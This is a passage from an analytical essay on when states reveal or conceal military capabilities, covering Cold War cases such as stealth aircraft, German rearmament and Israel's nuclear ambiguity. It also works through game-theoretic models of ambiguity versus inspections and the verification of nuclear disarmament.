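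The change from silence to publicity fits the theory, but the earlier silence was incomplete. Time's *Russia*, a magazine article from the late 1960s, described a Navy computer that had stored the sounds of most Soviet submarines, and chases meant to teach Soviet crews respect for American hunters. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to infer that the Navy meant to hunt missile submarines. So the Soviets could have guessed the Navy's intentions without Walker, and the main secret was how well the Navy was doing.

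The American estimate of r may also have been wrong. The foreword to Cote's history of the Navy's contest with Soviet submarines dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s, just when American officials were relying on the Soviets' inability to build them. Long judges the publicity "fairly effective" at shaping the competition, and that may still be right, since the Soviet Union had only a few years left to use its quiet submarines. But the formula leaves out the risk that publicity that discouraged the Soviets from competing also gave them a reason to fire early in a crisis, since missile submarines are the forces most likely to survive a first strike.

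### A secret kept and a secret spent

In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING, intended to interfere with the Soviet command system, including control of strategic nuclear forces. Green and Long think the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily, and may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The Americans never signalled that they had this capability, as the theory predicts, although the evidence that the programme existed comes from a hostile intelligence service.

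If the report is accurate, revealing CANOPY WING might also have pushed Soviet leaders to fire sooner, since it threatened to cut them off from their missiles. A state can also use a secret capability without revealing it. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models a secret attack like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. In the model, the target never sees the attack but becomes less certain that its weapons programme will succeed, so it might abandon the programme even though no threat has deterred it.

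The other case began on 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Moscow gave a false account, and the Reagan administration exposed the lie by releasing intercepted radio conversations of Soviet air defence forces, although this showed the Soviets that outsiders were listening. Green and Long suggest that the release did little harm to American intelligence, because the United States had many other ways to listen, new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and the Soviet Air Defence Forces were powerful enough within the bureaucracy to resist an overhaul. This is good evidence that a state will give up a secret for political gain when the loss is small, but the gain in this case had nothing to do with deterrence.

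### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, recommends revealing what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it. For example, a navy might show that it can hit ships from hundreds of miles away but hide the technical data on its missiles and sensors. Deterrence requires an enemy to know about the capability but not the technical data, which would be much more useful to its engineers. In the formula, hiding the method lowers r and leaves most of V intact.

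Stealth aircraft are the best example. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, traces how the secret came out in stages. The trade magazine Aviation Week reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was funding studies of an aircraft that could evade radar. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, announced the technology on 22 August 1980 and said that it "alters the military balance significantly". He did not disclose that the Air Force had been working since November 1978 on an operational stealth aircraft, the F-117. It entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon did not show it to the public until 10 November 1988.

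Meanwhile, American officials allegedly used the "Farewell Dossier" to feed the Soviets false information about stealth and other programmes, according to Green and Long. The dossier, which French intelligence had obtained, showed what Western technology the KGB, the Soviet security service, was trying to steal. A 1988 CIA assessment found that what the Soviets knew had helped them to anticipate the threat, but found no evidence of a Soviet system able to counter it. A model kit of an "F-19 Stealth Fighter", sold in 1986, looked little like the real aircraft.

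Washington also had an unusually good estimate of r. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the CIA from 1977 to 1985, although some writers doubt his value. In 1985 American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least ten years. Most governments deciding whether to reveal a secret have no such source.

Politics and budgets also influenced decisions to reveal stealth. Brown made his announcement partly to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, and the programme would soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics, then waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. It's unclear how much the secret deterred anyone. Mahnken notes that nobody knew how effective stealth would be until the aircraft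 saw combat, and its first serious test was the 1991 war against Iraq. But the Soviets responded to the F-117 by raising their air defence budget by 8% a year, which suggests they took it seriously.

Rivals can also copy what they see. In *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange of letters, David Allison and Stephen Herzog warn that revealing a clandestine capability could help the technology spread, and Green and Long reply. The two-variable version of the theory leaves this danger out, because u and r measure only what the owner loses when a rival learns to counter the weapon. A state that copies the weapon can also use it against the owner or sell it to someone else. Brodie's point that a weapon's existence is often its most important secret applies here too, because once a rival's engineers know that something works, they know it's worth trying.

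Adding the harm from rivals copying the technology to the right side of the formula would make revelation less attractive, especially for technologies that are easy to reproduce. It is hard to judge the size of that harm from the case of stealth. In 1984 the CIA was certain that the Soviets had had no stealth programme in the 1970s, and it expected any new one to take about a decade. China later built a stealth fighter, the J-20, that resembles the American F-35. In the podcast episode with Long, the former NATO official Ernest Herold attributed this to months of access to the files of Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer. Long replied that it was unclear how much the Chinese had obtained beyond the aircraft's basic shape. If Herold is right, the technology spread by theft, and keeping quiet about it would not have helped.

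### Revealing weapons to provoke a response

Green and Long treat an adversary's countermeasures as a drawback of revealing a secret, but Mahnken thinks provoking them can be the purpose. By "selective disclosure" he means revealing or demonstrating a capability so that a rival will react, preferably by wasting money. The Soviets built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile at great expense to stop fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. Neither worked well against the B-52 bombers that the Americans did have, which were meant to attack at low altitude. Mahnken therefore asks how important the rival thinks the weapon is, how its bureaucracy will respond, how fast and at what cost it can counter the weapon, and how soon the owner can take the next step.

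His best-documented case is a deception planned for the Homing Overlay Experiment, four tests in 1983 and 1984 in which the US Army tried to hit a missile warhead with an interceptor. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed so badly that the directors never set off the explosives. For the fourth test, they removed the explosives but illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it.

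The Pentagon dropped the deception programme, partly because it feared that discovery would make the Soviets doubt other American technology. Mahnken cites the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that his leaders treated President Reagan's missile defence plans as a real threat. But Dobrynin was talking about Reagan's statement, so we can learn little from his account about whether the rigged tests fooled anyone in Moscow.

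China and Russia also reveal parts of their secret weapons. In 2015, China paraded its DF-21D anti-ship missile after years of concealing new weapons, and Russian television broadcast a drawing of a giant nuclear torpedo in what was presented as an accident. Lewis had advised letting the rival believe it found the information by accident, but that explanation probably convinces few analysts when the source is state television.

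A state can also make its arsenal look larger than it is. At a 1955 air parade, the Soviet Air Force flew its few M-4 bombers past spectators in a way that made them look like a much larger force. The bluff made the Soviets look stronger for a year or two, but it also raised American fears of a "bomber gap." The United States responded by building more bombers, which left the Soviets further behind.

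### Germany announces a breach

Revealing only part of a secret weapon works for stealth because a rival needs to know the method before it can build a countermeasure. It doesn't help a state whose weapon is illegal, because showing that the weapon works proves the breach, even if the state hides the technical details.

Germany faced this problem after the First World War. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and forbade conscription, tanks, submarines and an air force. German officers began to evade these limits almost immediately, and from the 1920s they trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, out of sight of Allied inspectors. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, find that fear of detection restrained the cheating somewhat, and that Germany offered partial compliance when the Allies caught it. But Britain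 and France often disagreed about how to respond, and by 1927 they were tired of enforcing the treaty.

After coming to power in 1933, Hitler expanded the programme until it was too large to hide well. In March 1935 Hermann Göring acknowledged that Germany had an air force, and on 16 March the government announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, about 550,000 men. Britain had published a white paper on German rearmament earlier that month, so the announcement mostly turned a shared suspicion into common knowledge.

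In the earlier example, a violator that expected 30 units of damage from sanctions benefited from showing its weapon only if it thought the chance of attack was above 30%. If it expects only 2 units, that threshold falls to 2%. Hitler had good reason to expect a small penalty. Britain, France and Italy condemned the announcement at a conference in Stresa in April, and the League of Nations censured Germany, but nobody imposed sanctions. In June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35% of the size of Britain's, including submarines, which Versailles had forbidden. Koch and colleagues describe the two Allies in the 1930s as more united than before, but favouring inaction and appeasement.

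Hitler also exaggerated. On 25 March 1935 he told the British foreign secretary, John Simon, that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air. It had not, and many of its aircraft were trainers or converted transports. Simon's colleagues readily believed that Germany had an air force, so the bluff hardly affected p but raised L, the damage they expected to suffer in a war. It worked on people who already feared bombing. Stanley Baldwin, soon to be prime minister again, had told Parliament in 1932, before Hitler took power, that "the bomber will always get through".

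Germany's announcement immediately sped up British rearmament. In May 1935 Baldwin admitted to Parliament that he had underestimated how fast the German air force would grow, and the government adopted a plan for about 1,500 front-line aircraft based in Britain by 1937. France signed a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union the same month. If Germany's leaders had only wanted to be left alone, the announcement would have gained them little.

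The crises that followed provide better evidence of restraint. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, in a further breach of the treaty, French generals counted police and party militias as soldiers and greatly overestimated the force they would have to fight. In August 1938, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, the Germans invited General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, to tour their airfields and factories, and misled him about how many of their newest fighters they were producing. He went home convinced that his own force would last no more than a couple of weeks. At Munich the next month, Britain and France let Germany take the Czech borderlands. A German air force study that September concluded that the air force lacked the means to do decisive damage to Britain.

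The bluff about German air strength probably reinforced a choice at Munich that the British and French governments were already inclined to make. Vuillemin had given ministers a similarly gloomy forecast that spring, before his tour. The French had also failed to act in 1936 because an election was near, mobilisation was expensive and Britain would not support them. In 1938 many people in both countries dreaded another war, doubted that anyone could save Czechoslovakia and thought its German-speaking minority had a reasonable case.

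Germany suffered little for admitting its breach, largely because of Britain and France, but other violators have faced more persistent opponents. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Koch and colleagues write that the Soviets had expected the Americans to find the radar and assumed that the response would be tolerable. The United States demanded for more than six years that the Soviets dismantle it, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government eventually agreed. America's allies had doubted that the violation was serious, and Koch and colleagues think it very unlikely that the allies would have kept up the demand that long if they had been parties to the treaty.

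## The case that doubt alone can deter

Rivals may hold back even if they aren't sure that a weapon exists. A state that shows off a weapon, as Germany did in 1935, wants to remove that doubt, but in the earlier example a belief of just over 5% that the weapon existed was enough to stop an attack. Some strategists conclude that a government can safely leave its rivals guessing. Two economists have gone further and argued that both sides can be better off when one of them has to guess.

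### Existential deterrence

The best-known argument of this kind is about weapons that everyone knows exist. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made it in *The Bishops and the Bomb*, a 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books on the American Catholic bishops' letter about nuclear war, and called it existential deterrence. *What Deters?* (Barnett, 2001) summarises it as the claim that deterrence succeeds as long as a state can retaliate with nuclear weapons at all. Nobody can predict how many missiles would survive a surprise attack, work properly and hit their targets, or whether the victim would fire as soon as it saw the attack coming. No attacker can therefore rule out a nuclear explosion on its own territory, so the argument goes that the existence of the weapons is enough to deter it.

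Suppose a state has 50 warheads, each with only a 5% chance of surviving an attack and reaching its target. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Wohlstetter's ten obsolete bombers each had about one chance in a million, so they gave the attacker almost nothing to fear. Bundy's argument therefore works for fairly small forces, but only if they aren't extremely vulnerable.

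Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy, reviewed the argument for existential deterrence in *I Exist; Therefore I Deter* (1988). Barnett quotes him as finding it "immensely seductive", because its criteria for nuclear forces are essentially negative. The forces should not be vulnerable, provocative, disruptive of arms control or prone to accidents. Once a force meets these criteria, the type, number, location and targets of its weapons don't matter. That makes existential deterrence a poor guide for a government choosing between two forces that both meet them. It is also hard to test, since any nuclear-armed state that nobody has attacked seems to confirm it.

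Barnett was attacking a more recent proposal by Admiral Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, who wanted nuclear powers to store their warheads at least 300 miles from the missiles. Turner thought the prospect of even one nuclear explosion would deter the United States and other countries too. Barnett accused him of assuming that everyone thinks like an American. Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing in the Second World War, and in 1918 Soviet Russia gave up about a third of its population and more than half its industry in the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk.

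These examples are weaker than they look. Germany and Japan were already at war, and enduring bombs is different from starting a war while expecting to be bombed. The Bolsheviks accepted their losses to get out of a war. But Barnett is right that the attacker's own estimate of L is what matters. If the attacker stands to gain 10, and puts its loss at 20 where Americans would put it at 200, the belief needed to deter it rises from 5% to 50%. This is a problem for small arsenals and a bigger one for arsenals that may not exist, because doubt can deter only when the belief needed is low.

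Existential deterrence differs from deterrence by doubt alone because Soviet leaders knew that the United States had thousands of warheads and were uncertain only about what would happen if they attacked. This makes no difference in the inequality, since a 10% chance that a state will use a weapon it certainly has counts for as much as a 10% chance that it has a weapon it would certainly use. In practice it matters a lot, because an attacker can send spies to find out whether an enemy has missiles but cannot find out before a war how many of them will work.

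Leaving a rival uncertain about a known arsenal also has risks. Mahnken and Evans (2019), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Limited Great Power Conflict*, point to the short-range missiles that Russia has moved into Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. These can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and outsiders don't know which kind is there. This may make NATO more cautious, as Moscow presumably hopes. But if a war had begun, NATO might bomb the missiles to weaken Russia's conventional forces, and Russian commanders might think NATO was trying to destroy their nuclear weapons.

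### Israel's silence

Israel comes closer to leaving its rivals unsure whether a weapon exists, because it has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. It built a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help from the late 1950s, and most outsiders think it assembled its first bomb in 1967. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave the Sunday Times of London photographs from inside the plant. In December 2006 the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, seemed to include Israel in a list of nuclear-armed countries during a German television interview, and his office quickly denied that he had meant to. Israeli governments have kept up this ambiguity, usually by saying that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East.

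Israel's formula depends on what "introduce" means. In 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then the Israeli ambassador in Washington, told Pentagon officials that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested nor announced it. Israel also does not say how many weapons it has, what kinds they are or when it would use them.

The United States had tried to stop the programme, and during the 1960s it sent scientists to visit Dimona several times. By July 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was advising him that the minimum aim might be to keep Israel's possession of the bomb from becoming an established international fact. Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that September. No record of what they agreed has surfaced, but the visits to Dimona ended and the Americans stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT.

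Kissinger's advice makes sense if the main danger was how others would respond to an open Israeli bomb. He worried that the Soviet Union might offer the Arab states a nuclear guarantee. Accepting a declared bomb in a friendly state would also have been awkward for the United States while it was asking other countries to sign the NPT. When India and Pakistan tested their weapons in 1998, American law required sanctions on both.

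Israel's neighbours did not like its silence about the bomb, but it suited them better than an announcement. In 1961 President Gamal Abdel Nasser declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. An announcement would have forced him or his successors to start an expensive programme or visibly break that promise. As long as Israel said nothing, they could avoid both, and Egypt campaigned instead for a Middle East without nuclear weapons. Israel's silence can't fully explain why Egypt stayed non-nuclear, since Egypt would have struggled to build a bomb anyway.

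Israel is sometimes cited as proof that doubt deters, but it is a poor example because hardly anyone doubts that it has nuclear weapons. Its refusal to confirm them mainly affects what other governments have to do about them. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann therefore leaves Israel after 1967 out of his study of states without bombs, noting that including it would make it easier to find evidence for deterrence without weapons.

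Israel's experience shows that a state can convince its rivals that it has nuclear weapons without giving them official proof. A treaty violator would want to do the same, but Israel is outside the NPT and so has no breach to hide, and the United States preferred not to make an issue of Israel's weapons.

### Why an armed state might refuse inspectors

Strictly speaking, doubt alone deters only when the attacker doesn't know how strong its target is. In 1992 the economist Joel Sobel analysed this situation with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In his model, which took each country's military strength as given, weak countries gained from ambiguity because strong ones could not tell whom it was safe to attack. Strong countries disliked ambiguity for the same reason.

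But it isn't obvious how the doubt can last. If armed states can prove they are armed, and the proof keeps attackers away, every armed state will offer it. An attacker can then conclude that any state that offers no proof is unarmed. Economists call this process unravelling, and it removes the doubt even though the unarmed states have revealed nothing. Doubt can protect unarmed states only if some armed states also have a reason to keep quiet.

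Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) supplied such a reason, using a model in which the weak country also chooses whether to arm. A big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that starts without them. The small power secretly decides whether to invest in a weapons programme, which may fail, and only it learns whether the programme succeeded. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

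The small power doesn't know what kind of leader it faces. A dove will not attack, a hawk will attack whether or not the small power is armed, and an opportunist will attack only if the small power is unarmed.

The big power also doesn't know whether the small power is reckless. Most small powers are normal and want weapons only for self-defence. A few are reckless (Baliga and Sjöström call them "crazy") and might, for example, share their weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons, but they can't tell whether the owner is reckless. If the big power sees weapons and concludes that the owner is probably reckless, it may attack for that reason. An armed state can therefore be safer if it doesn't reveal its weapons.

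Doubt alone can deter only if the big power fears a reckless armed state more than it fears fighting one. Otherwise, showing weapons always makes an attack less likely, so armed states would show theirs and silence would no longer create doubt. North Korea's vice foreign minister gave visiting American scientists a similar reason for silence in 2004. He said that reporting that the North already had nuclear weapons might lead the United States to act against it.

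Baliga and Sjöström find two patterns of behaviour in which neither side can do better by changing what it does if the other does not change. Under full disclosure, the small power always reveals whether it is armed, and under full ambiguity it never does.

### A worked example

Suppose the big power gains *a* by attacking an unarmed target, where *a* is equally likely to be any number from −5 to 15. The target knows this range but not the actual value. The big power gains 10 less if the target is armed. If it leaves an armed target alone, it loses 1 if the target is normal and 12 if the target is reckless, and there is a 10% chance that the target is reckless. The target loses 20 if it is attacked while unarmed and 10 if it is attacked while armed. It loses 3 by investing in weapons, and the investment succeeds half the time. The loss from inspections is almost zero.

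If the big power leaves an armed target alone, it loses 2.1 on average (10% of 12 plus 90% of 1). It will therefore attack a target it knows to be armed only if *a* − 10 is greater than −2.1, so *a* must be above 7.9. By this measure, 25% of possible big powers are doves, about 39% are opportunists and about 36% are hawks.

Under full disclosure, everyone but the doves attacks an unarmed target, so a target that doesn't invest has a 75% chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 15. A normal target that invests loses 3 by doing so. Half the time the investment fails, and the target still has a 75% chance of losing 20. Half the time it succeeds, and the target has about a 36% chance of losing 10. Its total expected loss is 3 + 7.5 + 1.8, or about 12.3. Since this is less than 15, a normal target always invests.

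Under full ambiguity, the big power has to decide without knowing whether the target is armed. If it expected every normal target to invest, it would attack less often, and investing would no longer be worthwhile. If it expected none to invest, it would attack so often that they all would. The balance is in between. Weapons save the target 10 if someone attacks, and the investment works half the time, so investing is worth exactly its cost of 3 when the chance of attack is 60%. This happens when big powers attack if *a* is above 3. A big power with *a* equal to 3 must then be indifferent between attacking and holding back. If *x* is the chance that a normal target invests, and a reckless one always does, this means that

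$$3 - 10 \times \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.9x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 \times 12 + 0.9x \times 1)$$

The left side is what it expects from attacking, and the right side is what it expects from leaving the target alone. The solution is *x* ≈ 0.77.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal target invests | 100% | 77% |
| Chance that the target ends up armed | 50% | 39% |
| Chance of attack if unarmed | 75% | 60% |
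| Chance of attack if armed | 36% | 60% |
| Chance of attack overall | 55% | 60% |
| Normal target's expected loss | 12.3 | 12.0 |

Doubt deters here, since it cuts an unarmed target's risk of attack from 75% to 60%. But armed targets lose much of the protection that visible weapons would have given them. Overall, there are fewer weapons and slightly more attacks. A normal target is a little better off because it spends less on weapons, although it expects more damage from attacks.

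Whether the big power gains from ambiguity depends on *a*. Hawks gain the most, because they attack anyway and now run into an armed target less often. Doves gain a little, because there are fewer weapons for them to worry about. Opportunists with *a* between about 0.2 and 5.8 lose, because they would have used the inspectors' findings to decide whether to attack. A big power with *a* equal to 3 loses the most, about 1.4. Averaged over all possible values of *a*, the big power gains about 0.26.

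In Baliga and Sjöström's explanation of the drop in weapons, a big power can't credibly promise to spare an unarmed country. If inspectors find nothing, an opportunistic big power will attack, so the country has good reason to arm before they arrive. Giving up inspections partly substitutes for the promise, because the big power then lacks the information it would need to exploit the country's weakness.

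The example also shows why an armed target keeps inspectors out. If the usual practice is silence and one target suddenly displays its weapons, the big power may take it to be reckless. The big power will then attack if *a* − 10 is greater than −12, so the chance of attack is 85% instead of 60%. Under full disclosure, every armed target displays its weapons, so the big power learns nothing about the target's character from the display, and the chance of attack is 36%.

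So a great deal depends on how the big power interprets an unusual act. Baliga and Sjöström defend the suspicious interpretation by arguing that a reckless leader values weapons more in peacetime, has more to gain from avoiding an attack, and is therefore more likely to gamble on revealing them. Their argument is reasonable, but a big power could just as well see openness as a sign of good faith. Both patterns can sustain themselves, so we can't tell from the mathematics which one two real countries would end up in.

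### How much the result depends on the assumptions

In this example, doubt also helps only within a narrow range of costs. If investing cost less than about 2.8 instead of 3, a normal target would invest every time, even under ambiguity, and the big power would give up inspections without getting any reduction in weapons. If it cost more than 3.25, a normal target could be content to stay unarmed even when it had no way to hide anything. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that the conventional case for inspections is correct when weapons are expensive enough. With different numbers the range can be wider, and they show that in some cases every type of big power, including the opportunists, prefers ambiguity.

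Baliga and Sjöström also explain how the 77% could arise without any president deciding at random whether to build nuclear weapons. Suppose that weapons are cheaper for some countries than for others, and that each country alone knows its own costs. Countries with low costs invest and the rest don't. The big power can't tell them apart, so it is in the same position as if they had all chosen at random.

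They also ask whether the big power could combine the advantages of both patterns by talking first. An opportunist could send a tough message demanding inspections, while hawks and doves, who have no use for the information, could send a friendly one. A small power that received the friendly message would be less afraid and less inclined to arm. But hawks want to seem friendly too. In the example, 60% of the big powers that send the friendly message go on to attack, and a normal target that receives it still invests about 95% of the time. The friendly message is much more effective if hawks are rare, as they probably are when the weapons are nuclear.

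Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, are more sceptical that doubt alone can deter. They begin by noting that if a country can protect itself just by seeming as if it might have a bomb, it has no need to pay for a real one. Other governments can work this out, so they have no reason to suspect a bomb unless some countries would build one anyway.

Benson and Wen compare two versions of the same confrontation, one in which the big power can see whether the small power has armed and one in which it can't. As in the earlier model, the big power can attack or do nothing, but it can also pay the small power to give up its weapons in a way the big power can verify. Some small powers strongly want nuclear weapons for their own sake. Others don't threaten the big power and would build the weapons only if they expected an attack.

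In this model, a case counts as deterrence by doubt only if it meets two conditions. Some small powers that would arm and risk attack under inspections must stay unarmed and safe under ambiguity, and both sides must do at least as well under ambiguity as under inspections. Some cases in the model meet both conditions, because a big power that sees a small power arm becomes more confident that the small power is dangerous and more willing to attack it. Less dangerous small powers, knowing this, may arm in self-defence. If the big power can't see who is arming, it hesitates to attack, and the less dangerous small powers can stay unarmed.

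But Benson and Wen find that this happens only when the big power is moderately worried and the motivated country values a weapon more in a war than it costs to build, and even more in peacetime. In most other situations, inspections are more likely to bring peace and prevent the spread of weapons. For instance, when weapons aren't worth building if doing so leads to war with the big power, inspections can keep everyone unarmed, because any country that started a programme would expect an attack.

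Their example is India before its nuclear tests in May 1998. India had never joined the NPT, faced two nuclear-armed neighbours, and wanted the status that came with the bomb. Washington put much less pressure on it than on North Korea and generally preferred its programme to stay ambiguous. But India is not a very pure case of doubt. It had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which it described as peaceful, so other governments knew it could make one and were uncertain mainly about whether it had usable weapons ready.

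The two pairs of authors disagree largely about what the big power wants. In Benson and Wen's model, the big power loses by attacking an unarmed country, so it has no reason to attack one that inspectors have cleared. In Baliga and Sjöström's, many big powers would attack precisely because the inspectors found nothing. A government that expects a rival to exploit its weakness has reason to leave the rival in doubt. If the rival is worried only about the weapons, the government is usually better off letting inspectors in.

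Benson and Wen also doubt that ambiguity helps a country extract money or other concessions. A big power may pay to end a programme it can't see, but it will pay more readily if it can check what it is getting in return. They think this helps explain why only four countries were outside the NPT when they wrote. The treaty offers members help with civilian nuclear technology, which can be worth more to them than ambiguity.

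Their results also include conditions under which inspections lead to more weapons and ambiguity leads to more war. The worked example has the same trade-off, since ambiguity cut the chance that the target was armed from 50% to 39% but raised the chance of attack from 55% to 60%. A big power that worries mainly about the spread of weapons might accept this, but it is less attractive to anyone who mainly wants to avoid war.

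### Deterrence without a bomb

A country can benefit from being able to build a bomb without pretending that it might already have one. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways to benefit, which governments sometimes combine.

Deterrence by proliferation is a threat to build nuclear weapons if another country does something unwelcome. The punishment is having to live with another nuclear power. In 1974 the Shah of Iran hinted that his country would get the bomb if others in the region did, and the American ambassador understood this as an attempt to discourage them.

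Deterrence by delayed attack goes further. The country threatens to build a bomb after a war begins and then use it. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that an attack on his country would lead it to produce atomic weapons and would start a third world war. The attacker knows the country has no bomb yet and may hope to win before it can build one.

Deterrence by doubt works on an attacker that thinks the bomb may already exist. In the early 1990s, the CIA put the chance that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons at about 50% (Fuhrmann 2025, *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*). With the earlier threshold of 5%, an attacker with that estimate would hold back if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that North Korea would use any weapons it had.

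Doubt has some advantages over the other two. The attacker already has reason to fear a nuclear reply, so it doesn't have to think several steps ahead, and it can't count on winning before the defender finishes its bomb. But doubt is also the most likely of the three to provoke a preventive attack, because the defender has to let others think it may already have built a bomb.

Deterrence by doubt also conflicts with reassurance. A country can calm its rivals by joining the NPT, accepting inspections and avoiding work on explosives. Fuhrmann calls a programme like this restrained. The more convincing the reassurance, the less anyone suspects a hidden bomb, which weakens deterrence by doubt. A country that races for a bomb keeps its rivals in doubt, but it can't use deterrence by proliferation, because rivals who expect it to build the weapon anyway gain nothing by holding back.

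To test whether this works, Fuhrmann and his collaborators identified about 250 plants and laboratories in 33 countries that have enriched uranium or reprocessed plutonium, the two ways of making the explosive material for a bomb. According to a book note by the researcher Sverre Lodgaard, 13 of these countries produced only laboratory quantities, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and ten built weapons. One of the last ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

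Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, studies pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 in which one side acquired this technology. He used their votes at the United Nations to measure how closely their foreign policies matched, and compared the change after acquisition with the change in similar pairs where neither side had acquired it. When the acquiring country had a restrained programme, the rivals' positions moved closer together by 8 to 12% over at least the first six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they moved apart by 10 to 32%.

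Other tests gave similar results. Countries with the technology and a restrained programme had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. American allies in this position eventually hosted more US troops. Countries racing for a bomb got less reliable protection, faced a significant risk of preventive attack and set off arms races.

These results are good evidence that a country can gain influence from a nuclear programme without building a bomb, but much weaker evidence that doubt alone deters. Votes at the United Nations are very different from decisions to attack. A country that chooses restraint may already be on better terms with its rivals than one that races for a bomb, and this difference is hard to correct for completely. More importantly, the benefits are largest for restrained programmes, where Fuhrmann himself says doubt is unlikely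 to play much part. Programmes that leave rivals wondering whether there is already a bomb have the worst results.

Fuhrmann still held to his conditions for success in August 2026. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), he named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to use this kind of deterrence. All three can make the material for a bomb, and few if any foreign observers think they are secretly building one.

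## The case that a suspected breach can steady a treaty

Suppose the nuclear powers agreed to destroy all their weapons, and inspectors reported that everyone had complied. The first state to build ten bombs in secret would then be the only nuclear power in the world, and it could threaten rivals that had no way to hit back. But if a rival might have secretly kept a few bombs, a state tempted to try this could not count on a monopoly, and it might decide to keep to the treaty. This argument applies the doubt in Baliga and Sjöström's model to the members of a treaty.

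In the running example, a state expects to gain 10 by breaking out and to lose 200 if anyone answers with a nuclear weapon, so a risk above 5% deters it. Several rivals together can create that risk. Suppose five other countries once had nuclear weapons, and the state thinks each has a 3% chance of having hidden some and, if it has, a 50% chance of using them. The chance of a nuclear reply from at least one of the five is 1 − 0.985⁵, or about 7%, and the expected loss is nearly 15. The state therefore stays in the treaty even though it thinks each rival is almost certainly honest.

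A 50% chance of use is a generous assumption, since a country with a few hidden bombs might not risk its own cities to defend another country. If the chance of use is 30%, the total risk falls to about 4.4% and the state breaks out. The best-known writers on hidden weapons accept that nobody could rule out a few such weapons, but most draw a different conclusion.

### Why nobody could rule out hidden weapons

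Several nuclear bombs would fit in a delivery truck, and they could be kept in any warehouse or basement. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, judged that a country could hide a few dozen from inspectors without much technical difficulty, and perhaps a few hundred. It could falsify its records to show that it had never assembled them, or claim that they had been lost with a submarine or blown up in tests. Only a few trusted people would need to know, and inspectors would probably find the weapons only if one of them talked.

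Inspectors can also estimate how much bomb material a country has ever made and compare that with what it has handed over. Even with complete and honest records, Fetter put the error at perhaps 5% for plutonium and at least several percent for highly enriched uranium. Figures in *The politics of verification*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, imply an American stock of about 100 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s. A 5% error would be 5 tonnes, enough for 625 bombs if each took the 8 kilograms that the IAEA assumes a state needs for its first.

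South Africa is the best real-world test, because it is the only country known to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six bombs in the 1980s, began dismantling them in secret in July 1990, and joined the NPT a year later without mentioning the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. His government then gave the IAEA a full history, a list of the people involved and permission to inspect any relevant site.

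The inspectors easily confirmed that six bombs' worth of uranium was in storage, but it was harder to check that there had never been enough for a seventh. The enrichment plant had produced much less than its design allowed, which South Africa blamed on accidents and on the time the plant had spent making reactor fuel. The plant's handwritten operating records, which the IAEA judged authentic, supported the low output to within 25 kilograms, about what a state needs for a first bomb. Comparing the uranium that entered the plant with the uranium that left it gave a much larger uncertainty, because the operators had kept poor records of the waste. Sampling the 370 tons of waste, held in about 600 cylinders, would have reduced that uncertainty, but the IAEA decided the extra confidence wasn't worth the cost.

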